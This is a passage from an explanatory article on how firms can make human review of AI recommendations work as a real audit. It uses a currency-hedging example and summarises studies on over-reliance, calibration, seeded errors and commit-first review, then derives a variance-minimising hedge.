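Unfounded confidence can also lead a reviewer to act on a mistaken view and reject a sound recommendation. The table covers 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and uses the earlier costs of €180,000 for each missed error and €20,000 for each sound recommendation rejected. Both analysts form a view half the time. The informed analyst's view disagrees with 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 20 per cent of sound ones, while the uninformed analyst's view disagrees with 30 per cent of each.

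| Analyst | Chance of acting on a disagreement | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound recommendations rejected, of 90 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 50% | 1.5 | 4.5 | €1.62m |
| Informed | 90% | 2.7 | 8.1 | €1.48m |
| Uninformed | 50% | 0.75 | 6.75 | €1.80m |
| Uninformed | 90% | 1.35 | 12.15 | €1.80m |

Making the analyst more willing to act saves the firm about €140,000 if the analyst's views are informative. If they aren't, it saves nothing, and the firm loses €1.80m, the same as it would with no review. The uninformed analyst still catches more errors after becoming more confident, so a manager who counted only the errors caught would think the review had improved.

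In the table, acting means rejecting, but the analyst can also challenge, which takes much less confidence. Under the earlier formula, a €5,000 check was worthwhile once the chance of an error passed about 4.6 per cent. An analyst who gives their own $8m figure only a 20 per cent chance of being right should still ask accounts to look for the missing $2m.

### Adopting an AI's answer without checking it

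Research at the Wharton School gives some idea of how often the chain fails when an answer is readily available. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from handing over a defined task, as people do with a calculator, while continuing to reason about the result.

In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a machine and its cable cost €1,100 together, and the machine costs €1,000 more than the cable. Most people think of €100 for the cable, but the answer is €50. One group worked alone. The other could open a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle. It gave a short justification with each answer.

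People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People who could use the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

The 79.8 per cent overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence because researchers assigned the groups at random. Access to a wrong answer caused people to miss about three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved. But participants gave no answer before opening the chat, so the results can't show whether they formed a view and gave it up or never formed one.

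Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, even though about half its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer, and the ratings did not differ detectably between puzzles the chatbot got right and puzzles it got wrong. Still, a rating 10 points higher went with 22 per cent higher odds of the person being right. But an analyst who feels 80 per cent sure of the $9m hedge after reading the explanation may have got much of that confidence from the explanation, so that confidence is weak evidence of how good their own analysis is.

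Shaw and Nave also tried a deadline of 30 seconds per puzzle. It lowered accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as they did without a deadline. The deadline apparently did harm by weakening people's own reasoning. Even an independent-minded analyst may have no view to defend with ten minutes left until the bank's cut-off.

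Paying people for right answers and immediately telling them whether they were right worked better. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they looked up, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and followed correct answers slightly more often. They still followed most of the wrong answers, but they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which few of the explanations in the previous section achieved. The experiment introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't show which mattered. A treasury would also struggle to provide immediate feedback, because the analyst waits 90 days to learn what the customers paid.

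### Matching confidence to correctness

Ma and colleagues measured participants' confidence before showing them the AI's answer, which the Wharton experiments didn't do. Participants read short profiles with details such as age, occupation and education, and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first of three experiments by Ma and colleagues, 94 people judged 20 profiles. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, from 50 to 100 per cent, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. The researchers count confidence as matching correctness when a person is sure and right, or unsure and wrong. Otherwise, the person is overconfident (sure but wrong) or underconfident (unsure but right). When people and the AI disagreed at first, people's final answers were wrong more often if their confidence didn't match their correctness.

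Only two answers were possible, so in any disagreement one side had to be right. The result fits the idea that people keep the answers they are sure of and give up the ones they doubt, so confidence seems to have a good deal to do with whether people act on a disagreement.

People with larger calibration errors also showed more overreliance (a correlation of 0.34) and more underreliance (0.40). Some of this may reflect ability. The overreliance measure counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, even if the person had chosen that answer before seeing the advice, so people who are bad at the task will score badly whether or not their confidence is misplaced. When confidence is compared with correctness one answer at a time, even a perfectly calibrated person counts as overconfident on one in ten of the answers they are 90 per cent sure of, because they get that many wrong.

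The second experiment compared three ways of improving calibration. It had 241 participants and no AI.

| Method | What people did | Effect on calibration | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Before rating their confidence, named the facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Improved | More mental effort and a more complex process; unsuited to quick decisions |
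| Thinking in bets | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No significant improvement | Needs a payment scheme, which serious decisions may not allow |
| Calibration feedback | Practised on extra cases, saw the right answer after each, then saw a summary of their over- and underconfidence | Improved | Takes time and needs cases with known answers |

All three methods made people more accurate than the control group, perhaps because they made people think harder. Ma and colleagues suggest that the coins were too weak an incentive for betting to improve calibration, and the largest stake was worth only 5 US cents. The payout rule also failed to reward people for matching their bets to their confidence. They won their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong, so anyone more than 50 per cent sure, whether 55 or 95, did best on average by betting all 10 coins. A penalty equal to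 the square of the gap between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) would have rewarded honesty, because the expected penalty is smallest when people state what they believe.

The control group had the worst calibration but rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the groups that considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. Asking analysts whether they are well calibrated is therefore unlikely to identify the ones who aren't.

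For their third experiment, Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method, reintroduced the AI and displayed its confidence. Of the 117 participants, 57 first went through a feedback session. They were better calibrated than the other participants and rejected correct advice less often. When they and the AI differed in confidence, they sided more often with the more confident one. However, they did not accept wrong advice less often, and their accuracy in cases where they had first disagreed with the AI, a stricter measure, was not detectably better.

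The participants who had a feedback session gave more accurate final answers than the other group, but they were also more accurate before they saw the AI's answers. At that stage they were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the AI. The session had given them extra practice with the right answers, which the other group didn't get. The gain may therefore come as much from training as from confidence, and Ma and colleagues recommend the method for training.

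The experiment also provides little evidence about confident AI errors, the kind that worry a reviewer most. The AI was wrong on five of the 20 profiles chosen for the first experiment, and it was highly confident on only one of those five. The AI in the third experiment was also right 75 per cent of the time, so if the mix was the same, each person saw only one confident error. Better calibration might even make such errors harder to catch. When the AI's confidence didn't match its correctness, people who had received feedback made more mistakes than the others, because they went with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI.

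A treasury could adapt the feedback method more easily for invoices than for hedges. In an afternoon, an analyst could judge whether customers paid 100 old invoices on time and then check the records. Quarterly hedges would take more than 20 years to provide as much feedback. But someone who knows how well they predict late payment may still misjudge how well they can size a hedge.

### People who rate themselves as experts

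Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 American adults eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or allocating investments. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, rated their confidence, read the AI's response, and could then change their choice.

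One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group in advance that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but they picked two of the middle four decisions at random and showed "No advice available" on those. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, always for a good option that the participant hadn't chosen.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, withholding advice on earlier decisions raised acceptance on the last two from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant.

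Withholding some of the advice seems to have stopped a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted it after starting with a wrong answer. Under constant advice, their acceptance fell from 56.7 per cent in the earlier decisions to 41.4 per cent in the later ones, although all the advice was correct. With some advice withheld, it stayed above 60 per cent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing one's own judgement with the AI's, and the self-rated experts reported less of that effort when some advice was missing. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

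The averages for the first two decisions, before the AI had withheld anything, are more revealing about confidence. They imply roughly these figures:

| | Confidence before advice | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves highest | 75% | 79% | 88% |
| Everyone else | 56% | 74% | 93% |

The self-rated experts began slightly ahead and ended slightly behind, because they turned down more of the corrections. With 115 people answering two questions each, chance could explain part of this. The experts weren't obviously overconfident, since on average they were 75 per cent sure and 79 per cent right. The problem was that they didn't know the AI was right every time. Reviewers who judge their own reliability well can still reject good recommendations if they misjudge how reliable the system is.

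Wolczynski and colleagues found that participants' accuracy on the early decisions did not explain their different responses to withheld advice. This suggests that people's opinion of their skill mattered more than the skill itself, although six decisions at most are a rough test of skill. The participants were also members of the public who reported their own expertise. The researchers' explanation might apply to an experienced treasurer who stops reading after months of sound recommendations, but the experiment lasted about 15 minutes.

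### Do confident reviewers audit and unconfident ones approve?

Confidence might go with catching errors for at least three reasons, and only one of them supports the conclusion that a firm needs confident reviewers. That conclusion assumes that confident analysts audit, meaning that they test the recommendation and base their decision on the result, while unconfident ones give an approval they would have given anyway.

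Confidence may lead analysts to scrutinize recommendations more, because people are more willing to do analysis they expect to be useful. Confidence may instead reflect skill, in which case making a weak analyst more confident wouldn't improve the review. Or confidence may make analysts stubborn, so that they reject more bad recommendations only because they reject more recommendations of every kind. An analyst who rejects a recommendation out of stubbornness isn't auditing it, because the decision doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is sound.

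An experiment needs both sound and unsound recommendations to distinguish stubbornness from skill and scrutiny. If confident people reject more of both, by similar amounts, they are stubborn. Separating skill from scrutiny is harder because researchers would have to change people's confidence at random without changing their ability, for instance by giving everyone the same training and then randomly assigning them an easy or a difficult warm-up test. They would also need to record each person's view before showing the recommendation, and whether the person then opened the underlying records.

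None of the experiments here does all of this. Shaw and Nave varied whether the AI was right, which shows that wrong answers do harm, but they didn't vary anyone's confidence beforehand. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned people to calibration, but the method also improved their ability. Wolczynski and colleagues measured self-rated expertise without assigning it, and their experiment included no wrong advice, so nobody could catch an error. Surveys, such as Lee and colleagues' 2025 survey of knowledge workers, have the further problem of relying on people's own reports of their confidence and critical thinking. Somebody who believes they check carefully will probably say so whether or not they do.

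The evidence therefore supports only the claim that confidence helps determine whether people stick to a view they already have. It is much less clear that confidence makes them form a view, and nothing here shows that it makes the view better. Analysts can be equally sure of the $8m because they checked the invoices against the bank's records, which is good reviewing, or because they have worked in treasury for 20 years, in which case they may not have checked.

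There is somewhat better evidence that trust in AI influences reviewers. In the first two Wharton experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its answers. Scores on a short intelligence test predicted resistance to wrong answers in the first experiment, but did not predict whether people followed the chatbot in the second. A firm that wants to know which analysts might approve recommendations too readily could learn more by asking how much they trust the system than how confident they are in their own analysis.

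### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers may also lose skills they stop using. An analyst who stops estimating receipts because the system's forecast is usually good will get slower and less accurate at it, and may not notice. Suppose the chance of forming a view drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the chance that the view reveals an error drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The chance of catching an error then falls from 0.15 to 0.06. The firm would see fewer challenges and might well conclude that the system had improved.

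The evidence for this comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 work by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosing without it. Finding abnormalities on a live image depends on quick visual recognition, while estimating receipts depends more on knowing the customers and following a procedure that the analyst can look up. An analyst's skill may therefore fade more slowly, or different parts of it may fade. For example, an analyst may remember how to build the forecast long after they have lost track of which customers pay late.

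In the Wharton experiments, people did worse on puzzles when the chatbot gave them a wrong answer. The experiments didn't test whether people could still solve the puzzles once the chatbot was gone, so they aren't evidence of lost skill. Detecting a loss would require testing the same reviewers without AI before they started using it and again months later, and comparing them with similar reviewers who hadn't used it.

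Judging cases and then seeing the answers might help analysts who have stopped estimating receipts recover the skill. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, one session of this practice was associated with better unaided judgement soon afterwards in people with no special training. New analysts who have only ever approved forecasts would have no skill to recover, and they may not know how unreliable their own judgement is, because they have never had to test it.

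## How can a firm tell an audit from an approval?

An analyst's signature on the $9m hedge looks the same whether they traced the invoices or only read the summary. How much the treasurer can learn from it depends on how readily the analyst would have signed a bad recommendation. A simple ratio measures this:

sign-off ratio = chance of sign-off when the recommendation is right ÷ chance of sign-off when it is wrong

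A firm can tell an audit from an approval by dividing the share of good recommendations an analyst signs by the share of bad ones the analyst signs. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio. At a ratio of 1, the analyst signs good and bad recommendations equally often, so the signature is only an approval. The higher the ratio, the more the review works as an audit. A sign-off multiplies the odds that a recommendation is right by this ratio. If nine in ten recommendations are right before review, the odds are 9 to 1, and a sign-off with a ratio of 3 raises them to 27 to 1.

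Two fictional reviewers, Karl and Ines, each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. As before, each error they miss costs €180,000 and each sound recommendation they reject costs €20,000.

| | Karl | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Signs off right recommendations | 98% | 90% |
| Signs off wrong recommendations | 90% | 30% |
| Sign-off ratio | 1.09 | 3 |
| Chance that a signed recommendation is right | 90.7% | 96.4% |
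| Wrong recommendations signed, of 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Right recommendations refused, of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Total cost of mistakes | €16.56m | €7.2m |

With no review, the errors would cost €18m. Karl's review therefore saves €1,440 per recommendation and Ines's saves €10,800, not counting the cost of their time.

Of the 160 recommendations Ines refuses, 90 are sound, so her refusals should usually lead to a challenge rather than a final rejection. Refusing often doesn't make someone an auditor, because a reviewer who tossed a coin would refuse 500 recommendations and have a ratio of 1.

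The firm should exclude compulsory escalations from the ratio, because an analyst who passes on a hedge for being over the limit has expressed no view on whether it is sound. A separate ratio for each kind of error also helps. Ines's 30 per cent could be an average of 5 per cent for duplicated invoices and 55 per cent for weak forecasts, if the two are equally common. Her ratio would then be 18 for duplicates and about 1.6 for forecasts, and the treasurer would know which part of her work to rely on.

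Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, as Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. A treasurer accountable for a hedge still needs to know whether someone like Karl or someone like Ines signed it.

### Errors that the reviewer and the system share

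An accurate reviewer can still have a poor ratio if they get the same cases wrong as the system. Suppose an analyst makes their own estimate, is right 80 per cent of the time, and signs off whenever the estimate agrees with the system's. If they are just as accurate when the system is wrong, they will repeat its mistake at most 20 per cent of the time. The ratio of their sign-off rate when the system is right to their sign-off rate when it is wrong is then at least 4. If the system had a 90 per cent chance of being right before the review, the analyst's agreement raises that to at least 97.3 per cent.

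Suppose the analyst works from the same ledger as the system and repeats 70 per cent of its errors. The analyst can still be right 80 per cent of the time overall if they are right in about 86 per cent of the cases that the system gets right. But the ratio drops to 1.2, and agreement raises the chance that the system is right only from 90 per cent to 91.7 per cent.

An analyst who sees the system's answer first can end up sharing its errors. If the system's total is $10m, the analyst will look harder for a mistake when their own total comes to $8m than when it comes to $10m, so they check a total least when it repeats the system's error.

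Hiding the model's answer from reviewers doesn't fully solve the problem, because people and models can make similar errors without copying each other. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human and language-model forecasts on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

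They also worked out when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI's forecast without knowing exactly how good it is. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, it is enough to know that the AI's forecast has at least some minimum positive link with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error)

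Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. If a fifth of the variation in an analyst's estimates is error, γ must be less than a fifth of δ for the analyst to safely count on gaining from the AI. For a better analyst, with only a tenth, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. So when errors overlap, weaker forecasters can most safely count on gaining, which Byun and Wilder interpret as a move towards automation.

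In their model, a person uses an AI to improve an estimate, whereas a reviewer checks the AI's estimate against their own. In both cases, it helps if the person and the AI have different sources of error. Similarly, according to the FSB's June draft, comparing one model with another is most helpful when the alternative uses different data or methods. An analyst could compare the forecast with the sales department's list of expected payments, provided the list doesn't come from the same ledger.

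### Override rates, review times and written reasons

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers refuse or change. Karl's is 2.8 per cent and Ines's is 16 per cent, but the rate depends on the system as well as the reviewer. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer and one who refuses one in fifty recommendations at random both have an override rate of 2 per cent.

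The override rate is even less useful when there are few recommendations. If a good reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors, never raises a false alarm, and reviews one hedge a quarter from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, there is a 49 per cent chance that they will override nothing in five years. A high rate is ambiguous too, since it could come from a bad system or a stubborn analyst.

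The FSB's draft suggests that firms using AI agents investigate when people consistently approve the agents' recommendations unchanged, which it calls "rubber-stamping", or override them in ways that point to pervasive misalignment. Neither pattern proves that the review was bad, so firms should respond to either one by checking a sample of the decisions. The draft also proposes performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. A bonus for the number of overrides would be a poor way to do this, since it would mostly encourage people to override more often.

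Review time can show that an analyst did not check a recommendation, but it can't show that they did. An analyst can't compare three invoices with the ledger in eight seconds, but an hour-long review may only mean that they left the screen open during a meeting. Faster decisions can also be more accurate. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports an experiment with loan specialists in which the format that produced the most accurate decisions took about 7 per cent less time than a fuller one. A list of the records an analyst opened is more useful than the time they spent.

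Written reasons are better evidence of an audit when they contain something the analyst could only have learned by checking. "Reviewed and consistent with policy" would fit any recommendation. A colleague can verify a reason that is specific to the recommendation, such as "The largest invoice is for $2.4m, the customer confirmed the date by phone, and I could not match the second entry." But an analyst can write reasons after deciding, or have a language model write them from the system's own explanation, so the firm should occasionally compare the reasons with the records the analyst opened.

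### Judging reviews by what happened later

Whether approved hedges turn out well is weak evidence of how carefully an analyst reviewed them, because exchange rates affect the result much more than the quality of the review does. Suppose that sound hedges leave the firm better off than no hedge in 55 per cent of quarters, and unsound ones do so in 45 per cent. The firm would need about 150 results to distinguish an analyst who approves only sound hedges from one who approves only unsound ones, with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At one hedge a quarter, that would take nearly 40 years.

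Researchers have the same difficulty. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), participants managed an imaginary portfolio of funds using future prices that the researchers had invented. Profits would have shown mainly whose choices happened to fit those prices, so the study measured decision quality partly by how well people spread their money across countries and industries, which they could control when they made their choices.

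A treasury can do something similar by choosing results close to what the analyst was supposed to check. A later correction to the ledger is good evidence of how carefully the analyst read the invoices, but the euro's movement over 90 days is almost irrelevant. If the accounts department removes a duplicate that was in the data on the day of the sign-off, the analyst missed it, even if the hedge made money.

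Hedging does have one advantage over lending here. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that a lender observes repayment only for the loans it approved, so it cannot tell from its data whether it was wrong to refuse the others. A treasury can calculate what a rejected hedge would have earned or cost from market rates and actual receipts, so it can include its refusals in the record.

### Seeded wrong recommendations

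The hardest part of the ratio to measure is the chance that a reviewer signs off on a wrong recommendation, because nobody knows about the errors that got through. A firm can measure it directly by adding recommendations with known errors to the queue. The FSB's draft discusses red-teaming, in which staff try to find an AI system's weaknesses. Adding known errors applies the same idea to the reviewer.

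For example, the firm might enter an invoice twice, move a payment date by 60 days, or change an order to sell dollars into an order to buy them. Five such errors are usually enough to tell Karl from Ines. He has a 92 per cent chance of signing at least four of the five, and she has a 3 per cent chance. Estimating one person's rate precisely takes many more errors. If someone signs 6 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent.

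Seeding also gives analysts immediate feedback. In the Wharton experiments, immediate feedback combined with payment helped people reject wrong answers, but those experiments used puzzles, and a hedge takes far longer to check.

The method has several weaknesses:

- Whoever invents the errors may choose obvious ones, so a good score on reversed orders doesn't mean that the analyst would notice a forecast that is slightly too high.
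- Seeding makes errors more common. If the system makes five errors a month and the firm adds another five, analysts have twice as much reason to be alert. That is welcome if the seeding continues, but it makes a one-off test look too good.
- Analysts who mistake seeded errors for real ones may lose faith in the system and start refusing sound recommendations.

The firm can reduce the last problem by telling analysts about the programme in advance and revealing each seeded error once they have decided. Software must also block any seeded order before it reaches the bank. Live seeding makes little sense with only four real hedges a year, because the fakes would outnumber them. The firm could instead hold a yearly session with old recommendations, some of them altered, although people concentrate harder when they know it is a test.

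### Recording an estimate before seeing the system's

In commit-first review, the analyst records an estimate before seeing the system's recommendation. An analyst who wrote down $8m can't later remember it as "about $10m", and the firm can see how often analysts abandon correct estimates and how often they abandon wrong ones. After a year of cash forecasts, the firm can also measure how strongly each analyst's errors correlate with the system's.

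The evidence that this improves decisions is weaker. Dreyfuss and Hoong usually showed specialists the loan application before the AI's signal. In about 90% of cases, chosen at random, they asked for the specialist's estimate both before and after the second piece of information. In the rest, they asked only at the end. Asking early made no systematic difference to the specialists' decisions or final estimates.

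This is only weak evidence against commit-first review. Only about 600 of the decisions made with AI help came without the early question, so the study could have missed a difference of three or four percentage points in accuracy. People who had to give an early estimate nine times out of ten may also have started making one every time out of habit. But the bankers in the German savings-bank experiment also assessed each loan alone first, and they still did no better than the AI. So commit-first review is easier to defend as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them.

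Commit-first review is one example of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or click to request it. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and an analyst who dislikes a compulsory wait can easily spend it on something else instead of considering the recommendation.

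Designers have since tried to make the AI's contribution itself provoke thought. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study in which one version of the AI argued against whatever answer the person preferred and another gave the evidence for and against every answer. Neither was better than a plain recommendation in all respects, and the task was simple text classification. In an aviation study they also describe, pilots over-relied on the AI less often when it supported them throughout the decision than when it recommended an airport.

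### An AI that comments on the reviewer's own reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues built an assistant of this kind, ExtendAI. The user writes down a plan and the reasons for it, and a language model returns the text with its comments inserted in bold. They instructed the model to point out gaps, such as two funds that hold much the same shares, without recommending particular funds, though it occasionally did. They compared ExtendAI with RecommendAI, where the user pressed a button to get suggestions of funds to buy or sell.

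The 21 participants, most of them recruited through the researchers' networks, managed a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old investor. Each used both assistants, in random order.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
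| Found that it gave new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Increase in countries held | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. After receiving the AI's text, people started trading slightly sooner with ExtendAI. They also examined more funds with it but felt less confident, which is another reason not to use a reviewer's confidence to judge how much they checked.

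The study is small and reports no significance tests. The number of added countries varied so much from person to person that the gap between 3.0 and 2.3 means little. RecommendAI did slightly better at balancing industries. The researchers also didn't insert any wrong recommendations, so the study doesn't show whether either assistant would help someone catch one.

The method would still suit the $9m hedge. The analyst could write, "I would sell $7m, because the three largest invoices come to $6m and the other customers usually pay late," and the system might reply that one of those customers has recently begun paying early. The firm should keep the analyst's original text, because only that was written independently of the AI. If the system's data contain the duplicate, its comments may lead the analyst to abandon a correct figure.

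### Simpler signals for loan specialists

Another approach is to give the reviewer less information by coarsening the signal, which means replacing a detailed score with a few categories, such as "above 50" and "below 50". Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this can help people who misjudge what a score means. Suppose a specialist should approve a loan at a score of 60 but distrusts the score and would approve only at 80. If both scores appear as "above 50", the specialist can't treat them differently and will probably approve both.

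The participants were 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each made ten practice decisions and then 50 more on real past applications, ten in each of five formats, and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. The AI's score, from 0 to 100, was its estimate of the chance of repayment.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 67.8% |
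| The application and the full score | 69.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Specialists did significantly better with the cut-off at 50 than with any other format, and took 42.6 seconds per application. The other cut-offs were no real improvement on showing no score, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain. Fifty was the right cut-off because wrongly approving a loan cost the specialist as much as wrongly refusing one. With the treasury's costs of €180,000 and €20,000, the corresponding cut-off would be a 90 per cent chance that the recommendation is right.

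Approving every application would have been right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the specialists were without the AI. Always following the AI would have been right 82 per cent of the time. The AI had all the facts the specialists had, and their judgement added nothing to its accuracy, so they improved mainly by overruling it less often when it was right.

Coarsening therefore helped people defer to a good model, which is useful when the main problem is that people reject sound recommendations. This isn't evidence that they got better at catching the model's errors. A signal with only two values would hide, for example, how much of a forecast depends on an order that has fallen through. The method also suits yes-or-no questions better than choosing an amount. A treasury might use it to flag invoices that customers will probably pay late, and keep the full range for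 forecasting total receipts.

### Is independent review worth the time?

If an analyst has to build a whole forecast before seeing the system's, the firm pays for the forecast twice and may gain little from the system. This is a valid objection to requiring separate forecasts for routine recommendations. A firm that demanded a full analysis of every transfer would soon get estimates that analysts had made up in a few seconds.

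For large recommendations, a full independent analysis can be worth its cost. Suppose it takes two hours and costs €200, the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the analysis catches 70 per cent of its errors. Ignoring false alarms, the analysis pays for itself whenever an error would cost more than about €2,900, or about €29,000 if the system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. Both figures are far below the €180,000 at stake in the hedge.

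The firm can therefore choose what to analyse according to the stakes. Out of 1,000 recommendations a year, 20 might be large hedges or changes to the cash buffer and 980 might be routine transfers. Analysing everything would take 2,000 hours, more than a full-time job. Analysing the 20 large ones and a random 5 per cent of the others would take 138 hours. The FSB's voluntary final guidance similarly calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) asks for oversight proportionate to an application's risks, complexity and autonomy.

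For routine cases, the firm should draw the sample after the analyst has signed but before the money moves. If it draws the sample earlier, analysts will know which recommendations to check carefully. A colleague who hasn't seen the system's answer can then do the full analysis, and comparing the two results shows how often the first analyst signed something wrong. Even if one recommendation in ten is wrong, a sample of 49 will contain only about five errors, so the firm will still need seeded errors to estimate the sign-off ratio.

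An independent check can also be quick. An analyst could spend ten minutes adding up the largest invoices before looking at the forecast. The total won't be good enough to hedge on, but it may be good enough to justify challenging the forecast.

A firm that samples by stakes can miss large faults if it looks only at the size of each payment. If the system has the wrong account number for a subsidiary and uses it in 300 transfers of €50,000, the fault affects €15m, even though each transfer alone hardly seems worth a two-hour review. The firm should base the sample on how much money a single fault could affect.

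## What must the explanation of a hedging recommendation show?

The manufacturer doesn't know how many dollars its customers will pay in 90 days, or how many euros each dollar will then be worth. A forward contract removes only the second uncertainty, and only for the dollars the firm has sold forward. The explanation of the $9m recommendation has to show how the system dealt with both, because a hedge can protect against the right currency move and still be too large or too small for the receipts.

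### The hedge that minimises variance

Let Q be the dollars the firm receives, X the euro price of a dollar on that day, and F the euro price that the forward fixes today. At $1.10 per euro, F is 1 ÷ 1.10, or about €0.909. If the firm sells h dollars forward, it ends up with this many euros:

R = QX + h(F − X)

QX is what the receipts fetch at the market rate, and h(F − X) is the gain or loss on the forward. The variance of R, which measures how widely the result could spread around its mean, is:

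Var(R) = Var(QX) − 2h × Cov(QX, X) + h² × Var(X)

This is lowest where its slope, −2 × Cov(QX, X) + 2h × Var(X), equals zero. The variance-minimising hedge is therefore:

h* = Cov(QX, X) ÷ Var(X)

If Q and X are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, the covariance is E[Q] × Var(X), where E[Q] is the mean of the receipts. Var(X) then cancels, leaving h* = E[Q]. A firm that wants only the smallest variance should therefore sell the amount of dollars it expects to receive, however wide the range of possible receipts.

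The relevant figure is the mean rather than the median, and it is below $10m because the forecast range is lopsided. A smooth curve through the three percentiles has a mean of about $9.7m and a standard deviation of about $2m. The explanation should show why the recommended $9m is $0.7m below that mean. The system may have applied a fixed rule, such as 90 per cent of the median, or used a forecast that the dollar will rise.

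### When receipts and the exchange rate move together

The assumption that the firm's dollar receipts are independent of the exchange rate can fail in either direction. If a weak dollar makes the firm's machines too expensive for Americans, receipts fall just when each dollar buys fewer euros, and a larger forward would compensate the firm for some of the lost sales. In a global recession, American customers might cut their orders while investors buy dollars for safety. Receipts then fall when the dollar is strong, and a large forward adds to the firm's losses.

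Suppose receipts vary with the rate along a straight line, plus unrelated noise, and the rate is as likely to rise by any given amount as to fall by it. The formula then becomes:

h* = E[Q] + ρ × σ ÷ v

Here ρ is the correlation between receipts and the euro price of a dollar, σ is the standard deviation of receipts, and v is the standard deviation of that price as a share of its mean. With σ at $2m and an illustrative v of 5 per cent, a correlation of 0.1 adds $4m to the hedge. The firm would then sell $13.7m, which is more than the 90th percentile of its receipts. A correlation of −0.1 would reduce the hedge to $5.7m.

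These large changes in the hedge reduce risk very little. At a correlation of 0.1, selling $13.7m instead of $9.7m lowers the standard deviation of the firm's total euro receipts by about half of one per cent. Most of the uncertainty in that total comes from the customers' payments, and a currency contract does little to offset it. The correlation is also very hard to estimate. With 20 quarters of data, its standard error is about 0.22, and an error of that size would change the hedge by roughly $9m.

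A treasury can reasonably start from expected receipts and depart from them only when someone can state why. If the system used a correlation, the analyst should see its value, where it came from, and what the hedge would be without it.

### An over-hedge is an open position

If the firm sells $9m forward and only $7m arrives, it has to buy the other $2m at the spot rate, the market rate for immediate exchange. Under the forward, the firm receives about €1.82m for that $2m, whatever the spot rate is.

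| Spot rate on day 90 | Cost of buying $2m | Received under the forward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 per euro | €2.00m | €1.82m | Loss of €0.18m |
| $1.10 per euro | €1.82m | €1.82m | Nothing |
| $1.20 per euro | €1.67m | €1.82m | Gain of €0.15m |

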